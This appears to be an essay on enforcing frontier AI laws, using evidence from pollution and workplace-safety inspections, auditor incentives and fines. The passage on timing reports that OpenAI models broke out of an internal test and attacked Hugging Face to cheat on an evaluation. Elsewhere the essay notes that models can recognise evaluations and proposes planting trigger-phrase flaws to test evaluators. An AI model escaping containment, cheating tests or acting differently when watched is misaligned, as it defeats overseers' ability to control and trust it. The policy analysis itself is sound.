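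In the Indian state of Gujarat, a very large increase in inspections achieved little because of which plants received them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. They assigned 481 plants by lot to receive extra inspections, so officials could not choose where the extra visits went, and left the other 479 under the usual regime. According to J-PAL's summary, each plant in the first group was due at least one inspection early in the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

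Gujarat's law set strict pollution limits and let the regulator close a plant or cut off its utilities, but the regulator had too few qualified staff to visit every plant as often as the rules required. The experiment supplied the missing visits, and the plants improved their compliance only slightly, which suggests that the shortage of inspectors was not the main cause of the pollution.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials could choose, they focused heavily on the suspected worst offenders. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection cut pollution three times as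 much when officials chose the plant as when it was chosen at random.

The threefold figure depends on the model being right about how officials choose plants to inspect and how plants respond. The experiment shows more directly that the added visits accomplished little and found fewer of the worst cases. Letting inspectors choose whom to visit also risks letting them leave a friend alone. In Gujarat, the benefit of the officials' knowledge seems to have outweighed that risk, even though the researchers judged their information about pollution to be poor. Better measurements would have helped the officials choose even better.

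In both the federal American study and the Gujarat study, inspections were worth more when someone used current information to choose which sites to inspect, so the studies don't conflict over whether to trust officials or a formula. Gujarat's officials did better than a lottery because they knew something about the plants. OSHA's formula did worse than it could have because it used old records and ignored other information the agency had.

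### When more inspections change nothing

In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues reviewed 23 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical and public health evidence. They concluded that longer and more frequent inspections "probably do not result in more compliance". For frequency, they compared workplaces inspected six times with those inspected more than six times, and looked only at short-term compliance. This provides some evidence about the effect of a seventh inspection but little about the effect of a first, which might bring most of the benefit.

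Mischke and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as low to very low. Their most favourable injury result, a long-term fall of 23%, came from a study of 818 firms. That study appears to be another analysis of the California one, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. A randomised trial of 1,402 workplaces found 4% more injuries among the inspected ones after an average of 21 months. Its margin of error was wide enough to include a 10% fall, so it neither contradicts nor supports the California result. Workers interviewed in some of the studies also had doubts about inspections, because they were rare and employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead the inspector.

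The Norwegian experiment is useful because it tested the experience of an audit separately from the threat of one. In 2007 the country's environment agency began checking about 2,000 firms that imported goods from Asia, such as electronics and toys, that can contain hazardous substances. It had hardly enforced the rules on these goods before. The economist Kjetil Telle helped set up a programme that randomly assigned firms to an on-site audit, a self-audit or no audit. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the official form itself and posted it back. The agency also wrote to a random group of firms to say that it would audit more of them and to remind them of the penalties.

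The letter had no measurable effect. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports violations at 41% of the audited firms that had received it and 33% of those that hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Audits worked much better. Among firms the agency had audited the previous year, 26% had a violation, compared with 41% of firms it hadn't audited. The improvement was 28 percentage points for on-site audits and 12 for self-audits.

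Self-audits also missed many violations. Officials found at least one violation at 54% of the firms they visited, while only 30% of the firms that audited themselves reported one. The lottery had assigned firms to the two kinds of audit, so the true rates should have been about the same. Some firms may have missed violations because they didn't understand the rules. But the effect is similar for a regulator that relies on companies' own reports, as regulators do under the American state AI laws, whether firms overlook violations or hide them.

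Telle suspects that the letter failed because the agency usually answered a first violation with a warning and a deadline, and punished only firms that ignored the warning. A company that expects a second chance can wait for an inspector to find the problem and then fix it. It also has a reason not to study the rules too closely. Some firms may instead not have read the letter or not have believed it, and Telle had no data to distinguish between these explanations. But his explanation also fits the success of the audits, and it is a serious objection to an enforcement ladder whose first step carries no penalty.

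### Inspections that companies can see coming

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency let many of its air-quality stations take readings only one day in six, and it published the dates a year ahead. The readings help decide whether a county meets the national limits on fine particles. Counties that fail face costly restrictions on new factories and can lose federal money for roads. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to examine pollution on the other five days.

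Near 1,193 stations that measured pollution one day in six, the air held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% in months after a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. There was no such pattern around stations that measured every day. When a station on the one-in-six schedule shut down, the gap around it disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days it used to measure.

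Nobody had to falsify a reading for this to happen. Local governments issue warnings on high-pollution days that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to start one on a monitored day. The forecast may have justified each warning, so someone who examined them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The bias appears only when the warning dates are compared with the monitoring schedule.

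Measuring every day yields six times as many readings as measuring every sixth day, but it cost only about twice as much per station ($41,000 a year against $21,000). At stations that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at those far from any daily monitor.

Even a monitor meant to run every day can be out of service when a bad reading is likely. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether shutdowns of American air monitors coincided with local governments' forecasts of bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this suspicious timing in 14 metropolitan areas. That is a small minority, but the local governments there stood to be penalised for what the monitors recorded.

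### Why some inspections worked

An inspection seems to work when it finds something that matters, the company can't predict it, and a consequence follows. The successes and failures fit this pattern fairly well. OSHA's inspectors went to workplaces with several times the national injury rate, arrived without warning, and typically fined the employer if they found a violation. Gujarat's extra visits went mostly to plants that weren't the worst offenders. The Norwegian letter threatened an audit that would probably end in a warning, and the American air monitors ran on a published schedule.

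That explanation came after the results, and none of these experiments varied all three conditions at once. The consequence may not need to be severe. OSHA often reduced a fine if the employer fixed the problem immediately, and Norwegian firms improved after audits that usually led to no more than a warning. A firm that has just been inspected seems to respond to modest pressure, but firms that have only heard about inspections probably need a stronger reason to act.

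Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, surveyed research on pollution, workplace safety and taxes and concluded that ordinary monitoring and enforcement have important deterrent effects, though deterrence cannot explain everything companies do. Much of that research lacks random assignment, so the small Norwegian experiment deserves more weight than a single ordinary study, but it doesn't overturn the other evidence for general deterrence.

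What inspectors check also matters. An earlier Norwegian study, Telle's *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, found no effect on emissions and questioned the agency's emphasis on institutional requirements over the emissions themselves. Similarly, if inspectors check whether an AI company has a safety committee, the company is likely to form one, but that may not make its AI safer.

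### Choosing models, stages and moments

OSHA's hardest problem is choosing which few thousand workplaces to inspect out of millions. A frontier AI regulator hardly faces this problem, because there are so few frontier developers that it can inspect every one of them every year. Once it also examines every release, it can improve only by noticing more in each inspection or examination.

Some of what made factory inspections work may be missing at frontier AI developers. Levine points out that a visit can help because the inspector gives the employer useful information or makes people think about safety. A small manufacturer may never have had an expert look at its machines, but frontier developers employ many of the world's experts on their own models, so they will probably learn less from a visit. More of its value will have to come from what the inspector discovers.

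Regulators should choose which models to inspect based on expected danger, as in the OSHA calculations. A model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor should get a full evaluation even if its developer has an excellent record, while a slightly cheaper version of last year's model may need only a brief check. Regulators can't copy the machine-learning method that Johnson and colleagues tested, because it drew on data from thousands of workplaces. They will have to rely on judgment, as Gujarat's officials did, and their information could easily be as poor.

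That is a good reason to assign perhaps a quarter of the checks at random. Random checks keep every developer uncertain, and they let the regulator test its judgment. If they find serious problems as often as the checks that officials targeted, the officials are no better than chance at finding danger. Duflo and colleagues could make this comparison in Gujarat only because some of the inspections were random.

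The timing of an inspection may matter even more than which model is inspected. The natural time to examine a model is just before release, but the developer chooses that date and knows roughly what the evaluators will ask. This makes the inspection predictable, like the sixth day on the air-monitoring calendar. By the time of release, the company may also have been using the model internally for months.

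In July, OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation they were taking (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An inspector could have found the weakness in advance only by examining the test environment while it was in use.

| Stage | What to check | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether test environments are really cut off from the internet; what the company's own monitoring has flagged and who responded | A random date during each long training run, and soon after an unexpected jump in ability |
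| Internal use | Which systems the model can reach; what it has done with that access; whether staff have switched off any safeguards | Random past dates, using stored logs, and after every serious incident |
| Release | Whether the company ran the tests it promised; whether customers receive the same model that the evaluators saw | Before launch for the most capable models, then unannounced through ordinary customer accounts |

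Surprise inspections are harder to arrange at an AI company than at a factory. If officials must ask for access to an unreleased model, the company learns from the request what they are interested in. It can't easily rebuild a model overnight, but it can change the model's instructions, tighten its permissions or move a risky experiment elsewhere. Some models can also recognise when they are being evaluated, even if the company's staff had no warning of the test.

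Finally, the regulator must be able to act on what it finds. The European Commission can order a developer to correct a fault, while a state attorney general can mainly seek penalties for violations. If an inspector found a badly isolated test environment at a company whose safety framework promised nothing specific about isolation, there might be no violation to punish. In that case, the state would learn more about the danger by inspecting more often but still couldn't reduce it.

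### What thirty-six people can do

The EU has the strongest inspection powers over frontier AI. Stan reported in July 2026 that the evaluation unit in its AI Office had 36 staff. Whether that is enough depends on how they spend their time. If each works 200 days a year and a third of that time goes to management, legal work and building new tests, the unit has about 4,800 person-days a year left for examining models.

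Suppose that ten companies each release four significant models a year, and that a team of five examines every model for twenty business days, the minimum that the Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators. Each evaluation takes 100 person-days, and all forty take 4,000. That leaves the unit 800 person-days for everything that happens before release, or 80 per company, which is two people for eight weeks a year. These numbers are invented but not extravagant. OpenAI alone released a preview and two full models between June and September.

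If each company released six models instead of four, the evaluations would need 6,000 person-days and the unit would run out of time before it looked at any training or internal use. Companies decide how often they release models, so a regulator that promises a full evaluation of every model lets them determine how much of its time goes to evaluations.

The unit could do much better by inspecting some models more thoroughly than others. It might give full evaluations to the ten most worrying releases and send two people for five days to check each of the other thirty. That would take 1,300 person-days and leave 3,500 for internal models, surprise checks and following up on incidents. The main risk is that officials would misjudge a model and give it only the short check, which is another reason to pick a few models for full evaluation at random. Outside auditors could add capacity, although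 who pays them affects how far officials can trust their reports.

Doubling the staff would help, but the Gujarat experiment suggests it might not double the results. If all seventy-two people evaluated finished models in the weeks before launch, they would see only the period when companies are on their best behaviour. A smaller team that could look at any week of the year would probably learn more.

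### Periodic visits or continuous access

Zou's evidence on air monitors supports continuous access, meaning a permanent connection through which officials can see selected records as the company creates them. Daily measurement eliminated the gap between monitored and unmonitored days for about twice the cost. With AI, the records might include how much computing power each training run uses, which models staff are using internally, what those models can access, and every alarm from the company's own monitoring. Computers already produce much of this information, so recording another day of it should be cheap.

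The comparison with air pollution has limits. A particle monitor measures something close to the harm itself, but an AI system's logs contain only what the company thought to record. Someone has to work out whether an unusual entry comes from a dangerous model or a harmless bug, and 36 people could spend all their time checking false alarms. A permanent connection into several rival laboratories would also be an attractive target for spies. Officials who work with the same engineers every week may come to share their view of what is normal.

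Periodic visits avoid some of these problems and allow deeper questions. An inspector can ask why a safety researcher's objection didn't delay a launch, which no one could learn from an automatic feed. But visits leave long gaps, and a company that has just had one can reasonably expect not to have another for a few months.

Combining continuous monitoring with occasional inspections would get much of the benefit of both. The law could require developers to keep detailed logs that they can't alter later, and inspectors could closely examine the logs from randomly chosen dates. A company would have to behave every day as though that day would be inspected, even if officials examined only ten days a year. Live access could be limited to a few signals that need a quick response, such as a model making an unauthorised connection to the internet.

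Random checks of past dates wouldn't stop an escape in progress, and they depend on complete logs. Mu and colleagues' study of air monitors suggests that a developer might let its logging fail during its riskiest experiment. The regulator should treat every unexplained gap as grounds for a visit, and it needs a second source that the developer doesn't control. Zou used satellite data for this purpose with air pollution. If a developer rents its computers, the nearest equivalent may be the cloud provider's record of when the machines were running and how heavily they were used.

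## Choose who does the checking and who pays them

Private evaluators could do much of the checking that a small public office has no time for, but the company being checked usually chooses and pays them. An evaluator that reports serious problems may lose the client, and one known for leniency will attract others. Because the company can hire someone else next year, it can influence the evaluator without offering a bribe or asking for a false report.

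Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies work under much the same arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited company hired its auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. They had created an exception in 2009 and 2010 in an experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, which ran alongside their separate trial of extra inspections.

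### What Gujarat's auditors reported

Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit since 1996. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the wastewater and the chimneys, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The court had tried to keep auditors honest by requiring them to have relevant degrees and renew their certificates every two years, and by barring audit firms from examining the same plant more than three years running. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

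The regulator still considered the audits useless for enforcement. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

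### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked 233 by lot for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
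3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

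Auditors earned the bonus by reporting a plant's pollution accurately, whether it was high or low. They gained nothing by passing or failing more plants, and the plants received no reward for a good report.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Their readings rose enough to remove nearly 70% of the average understatement relative to the engineers' measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from more honest auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at those plants.

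Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop came from cleaner wastewater, and any change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the drop, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, officials threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time. When a plant was less than 50% over, they made these threats less than 10% of the time. Moderate polluters seem to have known that they had little to fear from an honest report.

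The researchers tested the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this was a before-and-after comparison and not part of the lottery. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor can take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody repeats the measurements. Even if somebody does repeat them, an auditor that hopes the plant will rehire it has a reason to be lenient.

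They put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Which auditors report more violations

Multinational brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing company, at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. An average audit listed 6.5 violations. When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, the figure was about 5.9, or 8% lower. Audit teams listed 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited that supplier before.

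Training also affected how many violations a team reported. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine auditing courses listed about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees had no clear effect. All-female and mixed teams reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams.

Some of the gap between supplier-paid and brand-paid audits may come from problems that auditors saw but left out of their reports. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on the serious ones orally or in separate emails.

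This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same supplier over time, which removes lasting differences between factories, but who paid was not randomly assigned. A supplier might choose to pay for an audit when it knows the factory is in good shape. Nobody repeated the audits either, so a longer list of violations could come from a stricter auditor rather than a more accurate one. Still, the result on payment points in the same direction as Gujarat, and the result on returning auditors is a reason to rotate them.

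### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

A government that pays the checkers itself must decide what to pay them for. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to show how paying a bounty for each violation caught could fail for AI. They studied a regulatory market, an idea that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In this market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one of them.

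In the model, a private regulator chooses to be thorough or lax. A thorough regulator spends one more unit of money and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a lax one catches none. The companies see which kind of regulator they face and then decide whether to take safety precautions. The government can't tell the two kinds apart, so it can't just pay the thorough ones more.

Under the bounty scheme, the government pays a regulator 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under the vigilance scheme, it pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit under each scheme, calculated from the model's formulas.

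| How the companies behave | Bounty: thorough regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilance: thorough regulator | Vigilance: lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The top row matters most because it describes companies that enforcement can influence. A thorough regulator deters them from cutting corners, so it finds no violations, earns no bounty and loses the unit it spent. A lax regulator breaks even while the companies cut corners. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the thorough regulator would still find no violations. Under the vigilance scheme, the thorough regulator keeps its payment because the companies behave safely, and the lax one has to give the money back.

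The vigilance scheme has a weakness too. If the companies would be safe anyway, a lax regulator makes more money than a thorough one (bottom row). In simulations where regulators and companies copy whoever is doing well, some regulators therefore become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return. Bova and colleagues also warn that a bounty could tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations, which their model leaves out.

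The argument against bounties assumes that companies can see how thorough their regulator is. If they couldn't, some would risk breaking the rules and get caught, and bounties would pay for at least some checking. The assumption seems realistic for AI, because a developer that works with an evaluator for several weeks will learn how thorough it is.

The case for the vigilance scheme depends on the more doubtful assumption that the government eventually discovers every unsafe company the regulator missed. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $1 million more than a superficial one that finds nothing. The evaluator gains financially from being thorough if the fee at stake is above $1 million when the government discovers every miss, or above $10 million when it discovers one in ten. A catastrophe would reveal a miss, but taking back the evaluator's fee afterwards would not undo the harm. In Gujarat,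 the repeat measurements exposed bad audits within weeks, and an AI regulator would need a similar check.

Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government inspectorate that is equally good at detection. The inspectorate deters unsafe companies more reliably, but it slows companies down when society would gain from letting them take risks. This drawback is the main argument from the model for using private regulators, and the argument is weakest for frontier AI. Bova and colleagues find that overregulation stops mattering much once AI could do enough harm to outsiders. They did not model collusion between regulators and companies, which was the central problem in Gujarat.

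### Who could check a frontier developer

State inspectors, private evaluators that the state assigns, and evaluators that the developer hires have different strengths.

| Who checks | Expertise | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State inspectors | Hard to recruit on government pay; a small team must cover every kind of risk | Strong if the law lets them demand models and records, as in the EU | No client to please, though some may hope for a job at a developer, and politicians may interfere |
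| Licensed private evaluators, with the state choosing and paying | Can offer higher salaries and compare several developers | Needs a law that obliges developers to admit them and protects trade secrets | Good if someone also repeats part of their work |
| Evaluators that the developer hires | Often high, and they get to know the developer's systems | Can be the deepest, because the developer trusts them, but the developer can withdraw it | Weak, since the developer decides whether to hire them again |

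A developer can withhold early access to its models as well as payment. An evaluator may need that access to do its research or keep its reputation, so it could have a reason to be lenient even if it is unpaid. The market is also very small. An audit team in Gujarat could take on fifteen plants and survive the loss of one, but an evaluator with four frontier developers as clients could lose a quarter of its business by annoying one of them.

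People also change jobs within this small field. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on California's law, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with such connections would have few experts left to choose from. But an evaluator with no financial stake in a company may still expect to apply for a job there.

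### The dispute over licensing evaluators

California and New York don't require an outside audit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. According to the Carnegie report, California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and ban financial ties and result-based pay, but a developer could still choose a more lenient auditor the following year. The EU's Code of Practice asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself.

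Congress is debating who may call themselves an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set standards for evaluators and require them to be licensed. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

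In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) writes that the draft sets no standards for these evaluators, would let them certify themselves, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

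The draft would also override some state rules on outside evaluation, which could prevent the Illinois audits from starting. And if the government tried to block a dangerous model, the court would not have to defer to the evaluators' findings. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. According to Hashim, Cimino also suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

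There is a reasonable case against strict licensing. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and a slow licensing process could keep out new evaluators or tie all of them to outdated methods. Bova and colleagues worry that high barriers to entry would weaken competition between private regulators. Even so, the regulatory market they studied has licences, and Clark, who co-wrote the original proposal for such markets, is a co-founder of Anthropic.

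The evidence from Gujarat supports Bullock's prediction about price, since audits there sold for well under the cost of doing them properly. But Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards and regularly renew certificates they could lose, and they still falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, and the supply-chain results suggest that a licence should put more weight on specific training in evaluation than on advanced degrees. But licensing would do little to stop competent evaluators from misreporting to keep a client. To address that, Congress would have to change who chooses evaluators, who pays them and who checks their work.

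### Adapting the Gujarat system to AI

A law could require each developer to pay a levy into a public fund, and have the regulator assign evaluators at random from a licensed pool and pay them a fixed fee. Even if only three evaluators were qualified, the developer couldn't pick the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator certainly would. Since returning auditors seem to report a little less, a non-renewable term of two or three years is a sensible compromise.

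Repeating a fifth of the evaluations would be harder than repeating a wastewater measurement, because two honest teams can test the same model with different methods and reach different conclusions. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could also encourage evaluators to run the same standard tests, when the most valuable evaluator may be the one who tries something nobody else has thought of. The second team should therefore start with what it can verify, such as whether the evaluators ran the tests they listed and whether the records support their conclusions.

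The regulator could also test evaluators by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. This was unnecessary in Gujarat because pollution varied enough on its own. For AI, a government laboratory could train a model with a hidden flaw, such as a willingness to help with an attack when a request contains a certain phrase, and give it to evaluators as an ordinary assignment. The regulator would already know about the flaw and could base part of the evaluators' pay on whether they found it.

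Evaluators might learn to recognise the planted models, and an evaluator that finds known flaws may still miss unknown ones. To limit both problems, the laboratory would have to keep inventing new flaws. It would also have to include some models without planted flaws, so that an evaluator that reported a flaw in every model would lose money too.

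## Set the size of the fine

Economists usually advise setting fines high enough to make breaking the rules unprofitable. American regulators have mostly fined companies far less than compliance would have cost, yet some of those small fines seem to have worked very well.

### Inspections with and without penalties

In workplace safety, inspections that end in a penalty are followed by fewer injuries than inspections that don't. *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) tracked 6,842 large American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and found that injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an OSHA inspection that imposed a penalty. The working-paper version, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, found no apparent effect from inspections without a penalty. It also estimated that OSHA's enforcement as a whole had reduced injuries in the sample by only about 2%, presumably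 because OSHA penalized few of the plants.

Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, found a similar pattern among Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005. Injury claims fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after inspections with penalties, and changed little after inspections without penalties.

Emile Tompa and colleagues at Canada's Institute for Work & Health screened nearly 12,000 citations and kept 43 studies for *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (2016). They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. They also found moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect, according to *Research: Penalties make workplaces safer* (2015), a post on an Alberta labour blog. Mischke and colleagues graded the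 evidence more harshly in their Cochrane review and called the effect of fines uncertain.

The main difficulty is that OSHA didn't assign these penalties at random. It penalises a plant because its inspector found something wrong, and in Gray and Scholz's data, 95% to 99% of penalties coincided with a serious violation. A plant with a missing machine guard can prevent injuries by fitting one, whether or not it is fined, while a plant with nothing wrong has little to fix. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the fine from the effect of finding the hazard.

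*The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2002) identifies another problem with the early data. In many inspections at the time, the inspector first checked the plant's injury records and stopped there if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average. Visits that ended there count as inspections without a penalty, but the inspector never examined the workplace, so their lack of effect is unsurprising.

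Penalised plants might also have improved anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. Gray and Scholz tried to correct for differences between inspected and uninspected plants. The correction raised their estimate from 15% to 22%, which suggests that inspectors had gone to plants where injuries were getting worse. So the bias doesn't necessarily exaggerate OSHA's effect.

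The effect also changed over time, and nobody has explained why. Using the simpler method, Gray and Mendeloff estimated that a penalty inspection reduced injuries by 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. The decline appeared in nearly every kind of plant they examined. Haviland and colleagues' results suggest that the effect later recovered. These unexplained changes make the effect an unreliable basis for predicting how an AI company would respond.

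Penalties probably add something to inspection, but they aren't always necessary, since Telle's Norwegian audits worked mostly without them. Gray and Scholz thought that a penalty worked mainly by drawing managers' attention to safety, and doubted that plants were simply calculating expected penalties. This explanation fits evidence from Pennsylvania, where injuries fell after penalties, even injuries of kinds that no safety standard addressed. A small fine may do less at a frontier developer, because its executives already hear about safety every week.

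### How one mill's fine affected the others

Studies of inspected plants miss a fine's effect on other plants (general deterrence), which may be most of what the fine achieves. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used monthly discharge reports from 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators issued only 24 fines for excess discharges, and the average fine was $48,000.

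In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine.

Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mill managers knew that the monthly reports let officials see most violations, but they didn't know whether officials would act on them. A fine on any mill in the state was good evidence that they would. The effect faded fairly quickly, and in the second year after a fine, the reduction due to reputation was only about 27%.

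The size of a fine seems to have mattered less than whether there was a fine at all. A fine 1% larger was associated with a violation rate only 0.11% lower, so doubling a fine would have cut violations by roughly another 7%. This is weak evidence about size, though, because there were only 24 fines to study, and most of the useful comparison was between states with a recent fine and states without one.

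A later paper by Shimshack and Ward, *Enforcement and over-compliance* (2008), looked at the amount of pollution instead of the number of violations. It covered 251 mills up to 2004 and 39 fines, half of them $9,000 or less. Discharges in a state fell by about 7% in the year after a fine. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already obeying the law, and the average mill discharged less than 40% of what its permit allowed.

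Even a mill far below its limit has reason to care about fines, because it can still exceed the limit in a bad month. Mills clean their wastewater with microbes, which work better or worse depending on temperature, acidity and other conditions. A higher chance of a fine gives the mill a reason to widen its margin below the limit. The same treatment removes several pollutants, so a mill that cuts one to avoid a fine will also discharge less of the others.

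Regulators tend to fine mills after bad periods, so discharges might have returned to normal without a fine. Shimshack and Ward guarded against this by comparing discharges after a fine with each mill's usual level rather than the level at the time of the fine. The effect disappeared when they reassigned the fines to mills at random, so a national trend is unlikely to explain it.

Their reliance on the mills' own reports is harder to dismiss, because a fine might lead managers to falsify readings. Reported discharges were no higher when an inspector was present, which is some evidence against falsification. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill beforehand, so a mill that underreported at other times could have cut its discharges for the visit.

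News of a fine would travel even faster among frontier developers, because there are few of them and journalists follow them closely. The first fine under any of the new laws will probably matter far more than its amount suggests. But the mills already knew that officials could see their violations, and doubted only whether officials would act. A fine for a missing document would show AI companies that the regulator punishes missing documents, but it would give them almost no evidence that the regulator can notice a weak test.

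### Publicity as part of the penalty

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. In 2009, OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first appears in the local newspaper. Comparing what happened around the two kinds of workplace therefore shows the effect of the publicity.

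After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same reduction. That number depends on the method of calculation. It was at least 40 in a 2017 draft of the paper, also called *Regulation by Shaming*, but even 40 inspections take much more work than a press release.

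The effect appeared only where labour unions were strong, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. This is probably because workers used the bad news to demand safer conditions, and nearby employers wanted to avoid the same demands.

An official press release would add less for AI, because a violation by a famous company will make the news anyway. But the regulator can add an official finding, which the company can't dismiss as a critic's opinion. Strong unions may not be essential either, because leading AI researchers have plenty of bargaining power when rivals would gladly hire them. It is a guess, though, that many would use that power over a breach of a safety framework. To get the most from publicity, the law should require officials to publish their findings and forbid confidential settlements.

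### Why small fines sometimes work and sometimes backfire

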